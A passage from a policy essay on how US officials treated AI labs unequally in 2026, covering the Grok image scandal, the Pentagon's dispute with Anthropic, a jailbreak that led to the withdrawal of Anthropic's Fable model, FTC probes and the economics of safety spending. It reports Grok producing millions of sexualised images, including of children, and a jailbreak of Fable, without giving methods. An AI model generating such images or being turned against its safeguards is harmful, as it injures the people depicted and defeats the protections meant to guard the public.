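Not all of these rows are comparable. A jailbreak that helps find software flaws and a tool that undresses people in photographs cause different harms and fall under different laws. The best comparisons are among the four labs whose models misbehaved in tests, and between the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and its treatment of xAI.

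### The Grok incidents

xAI sold Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions other systems refused. In December 2025 it gave all users tools to generate and edit images. In the eight days from late that month, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Grok created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on Musk's platform X, including 23,000 that showed children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) adds that almost 30 per cent of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after somebody had flagged them.

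Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and the European Union opened an investigation. xAI limited image generation to paying users, which in Virginia's view "simply made that generation profitable".

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's evidence includes Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports such users to the police.

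White House guidance already required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to stop using it if they could not reduce the risks, according to *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators in September 2025 that the consequences for models that were not "truth seeking" would be "pretty harsh". Yet the Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, while its inventory still listed the testing as "in-progress". Shortly after the image scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

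Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that, according to Tech Policy Press, had already joined others in asking the White House budget office to withdraw Grok from federal use. But the Energy Department's inventory and Hegseth's announcement do not depend on Branch's opinion of xAI. Officials had a criterion that plainly called for a review of Grok, and by February they had not announced one.

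### Explanations other than favouritism

Capability explains much of what happened in June 2026, when officials stated a threshold and then applied it to the next lab that crossed it. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not passed Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon*, 14 June). Less than two weeks after that report, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. By 26 June, OpenAI and Anthropic could offer their strongest models only to approved customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

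That explanation accounts for who faced restrictions better than for how harsh the restrictions were. Anthropic got an ultimatum and an export order, while OpenAI got a request. One reason is that Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Another, on the administration's account, is that the two chief executives behaved differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI "czar", wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's side disputes that Amodei refused. Officials may also have had intelligence that they did not share. Nolan cites a Semafor report that they suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, though Anthropic said nobody at the White House had told it this.

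Going easier on a company that cooperates can be good policy. The EPA did this for factories that reported and fixed their own violations. But the leniency should depend on how quickly the company removes the danger, not on how agreeable its chief executive is. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the export order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

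The FTC's investigation looks more even-handed. The agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, although OpenAI had been on better terms with the administration. Curi reports that state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that day for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Google and Meta had disclosed accidents too, but the FTC may have started with the two labs whose models had the most serious known break-ins. It has said that more demands will follow.

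Publicity about the FTC's demands for testimony was uneven. On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from the company's executives, but it did not name the people at other AI companies who had received similar demands. Even if the FTC sent everyone the same letter, only Anthropic had to explain it to investors that day. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny.

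Anthropic's share filing warned that its views on safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is weak evidence of unfair treatment, since a company selling shares has good reason to list everything that might go wrong. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that such warnings are common and that SpaceX's filing also discussed its relations with government.

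Favouritism is harder to dismiss in the Pentagon's case. After Anthropic insisted on two limits, the government ordered every federal agency to drop its products, which a federal judge found in August to be retaliation for the company's speech. The Pentagon later made agreements for classified use with seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*. An official could reasonably explain the purchase of Grok by saying that image generation has nothing to do with military analysis and that the Pentagon may buy from suppliers who accept its terms. But this does not explain why a contract dispute made Anthropic a security risk while Grok's record prompted no visible reassessment.

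Political loyalty doesn't fully explain the Pentagon's actions. PBS reports that during the dispute Musk wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", while Sam Altman of OpenAI questioned the Pentagon's threats on television and suggested that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI still won its agreement within hours, so Altman's criticism evidently did not disqualify a company that was willing to sign.

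State officials also make political choices. Both attorneys general who sued over Grok are Democrats. According to Brookings, Missouri's Republican attorney general complained that chatbots appeared to "disregard objective historical facts" about Trump, and wrote to four of xAI's competitors but not to xAI. A nonpolitical explanation is more plausible for the Grok lawsuits than for the Missouri letters, because Virginia alleges that most major developers had built in the safeguards that xAI left out.

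### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who was still the AI czar in October 2025, instead accused Anthropic of acting unfairly. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his claim that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting officials to serve a company's interests instead of the public's, for example by writing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

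Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal that borrowed Vice President JD Vance's words (Fortune, 2025). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts, after another investor, Gavin Baker, relayed a second-hand story that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune, 2026).

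The economic part of the charge is plausible. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would put many start-ups out of business. Anthropic has also asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, which could protect established labs if it covered everyone. In October 2026 the administration made a similar complaint about several companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Such an agreement might make AI safer, but it might also protect the companies' lead.

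The laws that states have passed give the charge little support. The Illinois audit rule applies only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so it costs Anthropic money and exempts start-ups. California's and New York's main duties also fall on large developers. A company that had captured its regulators would not normally face an export ban, a supply chain designation and an FTC investigation. Anthropic may have tried to capture them and failed, but Sacks would then need evidence of its motive beyond its support for safety rules, which a sincere company would probably support too.

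Sacks had interests of his own as the founder of Craft Ventures, an investment firm. His phone call to the president stopped the signing of the May order on AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote an official as saying that Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody". A private investor changing federal policy without other officials knowing about his call is at least as worrying as a lab arguing publicly for regulation.

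If officials believed Sacks, they may have treated Anthropic differently without meaning to punish it. Someone who thinks a company's warnings are a sales tactic will take a slow answer about a jailbreak as more evidence of bad faith. The company still gets harsher treatment because of its opinions, and competitors can see that they will attract less suspicion if they talk less about danger.

### What unequal enforcement does to safety spending

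Branch fears that other suppliers will conclude that "political influence can substitute for safety performance". A hypothetical example illustrates how much money this could shift.

A hypothetical lab faces a 20 per cent chance of a government sanction that would cost it $1 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. If officials punish labs according to how safe their models are, spending $50 million on better safeguards cuts the chance to 10 per cent and the expected loss to $100 million. If they go by political standing instead, the same safeguards cut the chance only to 19 per cent, while $20 million of lobbying cuts it to 10 per cent.

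| What officials respond to | What the lab buys | Cost | Expected saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safeguards | $50 million | $100 million | Gains $50 million |
| Political standing | Safeguards | $50 million | $10 million | Loses $40 million |
| Political standing | Lobbying | $20 million | $100 million | Gains $80 million |

The general condition is that safety spending responds to how far it lowers the chance of punishment. A lab that cares only about money will buy safeguards if

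(chance of punishment without them − chance with them) × cost of the punishment > cost of the safeguards.

How strongly the threat of punishment encourages a lab to buy safeguards depends on how much they lower its chance of being punished, not on how high that chance is overall. A lab that faces a 90 per cent chance whatever it does has no more reason to buy safeguards than one that faces no chance.

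Larger penalties do not solve the problem. If the safeguards lower the chance of a sanction by only one percentage point, the sanction would have to cost more than $5 billion before they paid for themselves. With a sanction that large, the $20 million of lobbying would save an expected $500 million. If officials raise penalties but still respond more to lobbying than to safeguards, they mainly make lobbying more attractive.

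Haphazard enforcement would be enough to weaken the incentive, even without proof of favouritism, because a lab cannot lower its risk much if punishment is almost random. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), by two lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the administration's approach "haphazard at best" and unconstitutional at worst.

Nobody has measured how safety spending changed a real lab's chance of punishment in 2026. A lab that studied the Fable case might conclude that such spending made little difference, since Anthropic gave Fable a larger safety margin than any earlier model and still lost Fable. It might also conclude that closer contact with officials before the launch would have helped. Some of that contact is lobbying, but giving government testers a model early is also a safety measure, so spending on safety and spending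 on lobbying overlap more in practice than in the example.

Labs also have reasons to be careful that are unrelated to officials. If the safeguards in the example prevented another $45 million in lawsuits and lost customers, they would be worth buying even under political enforcement. Some labs also accept a loss for their principles. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), reported that Anthropic told investors about the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" and had no plans to change its behaviour. Companies with less money or weaker convictions may be unable or unwilling to do the same.

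### Rivals and partners as informants

Officials with few experts of their own depend on people in the industry to point out problems. Competitors are useful because they have the skill to find flaws and a strong motive to look for them. The government may have sought such help in June. Nolan reports that a source told Politico officials had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, and that an Amazon spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks".

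The shutdown hurt Amazon's own business, but Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude. Even if its report was accurate and public-spirited, it could still have led to unequal treatment, because officials heard about a jailbreak in one company's model but not about the same weakness in others. A competitor has no duty to disclose that its own model has the same weakness, and it can hold back a finding until the week of a rival's launch.

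Before acting against one lab, officials could run the reported technique on every comparable model, including the informant's. Anthropic did roughly this after the shutdown. CAISI could do it sooner, since by June it had testing agreements with most of the leading labs, and with less suspicion of bias. A comparison might take a few days, which officials may not have in an emergency, but they can ask for a short pause first and make any longer restriction depend on the results.

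### Lists of who goes first

Under the June order, labs that release a powerful model in stages can choose the first users, or "trusted partners", together with officials. CNBC reported in July that each choice would need the federal government's approval, though the White House denied approving releases.

A place on the list can give a company a large advantage over its competitors. A bank that gets a model two weeks early can use it to find and fix security flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool, while a smaller bank that isn't on the list has to wait. A security firm with early access can sell the results to customers its competitors cannot serve. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that such lists give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", especially when a classified test decides which models qualify. They still supported the plan because they thought the danger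 of cyberattacks justified that risk.

The choice would not be neutral if the labs made it alone. Quartz (2026) notes that large enterprise customers were among the most common beneficiaries when Anthropic and OpenAI did so. Officials could improve the selection by adding rural hospitals and small water companies, which an attack could seriously harm but which offer labs little business. Officials may also know things that a lab does not, such as a customer's suspected ties to China.

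The lists would be easier to defend if the government published its grounds for including an organisation and gave those it rejected a way to object. It could still withhold the members' names, which might show attackers where to look. Without published grounds, a hospital that officials left out cannot know whether it failed a security check or just lacked a contact in Washington. The hospital may also turn to another model, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July and Quartz described as closing in on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

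### The burden on small firms

The venture capital firm a16z argues that informal pressure hurts start-ups most. It says executives at large companies often have friends in government, employees to handle its requests and the means to fight back in public, while most start-ups have no presence in Washington. A start-up threatened with an enforcement action could fail before a court heard the case, with little press coverage. Formal rules give small companies some protection because an agency normally has to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits before adopting it, which an official making a phone call does not have to do.

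a16z makes money by investing in start-ups, and many of them would profit from lighter regulation of AI. Its article names no small AI developer that gave in to officials. Sacks, who made a similar complaint about the "startup ecosystem", is also an investor. Their interest is a reason to check the argument, not to reject it.

Past cases give some support to the idea that smaller firms yield more readily to informal pressure. Rhode Island's booksellers obeyed the state commission almost completely, while Facebook argued with the White House for months. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on smaller firms. If answering a 50-page demand for documents costs $2 million in legal fees and staff time, a lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with $4 million in revenue spends half.

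So far, federal safety pressure has fallen mainly on the largest labs. The companies that lost a model, delayed one or signed the Accord were all very large, and the voluntary testing framework covers only state-of-the-art models. Small firms face a more indirect risk, because customers or insurers could later expect every developer to meet the safety standards that the Accord's six signatories have agreed to write together. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports that critics suspect the safety campaign aims to sideline American companies that favour more open models.

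Small firms could also lose if officials stopped contacting companies altogether. a16z says start-ups may benefit most from useful government warnings because they have fewer other contacts with officials. The JAWBONE Act, which a16z supports, would leave room for such warnings but would do little for a start-up that an official presses to delay a release. A law that defines which companies it covers can help more directly. A start-up can confirm from the $500 million threshold in the Illinois audit rule that it is exempt, but has no similar way to check whether an official's suggestion was meant for companies of its size.
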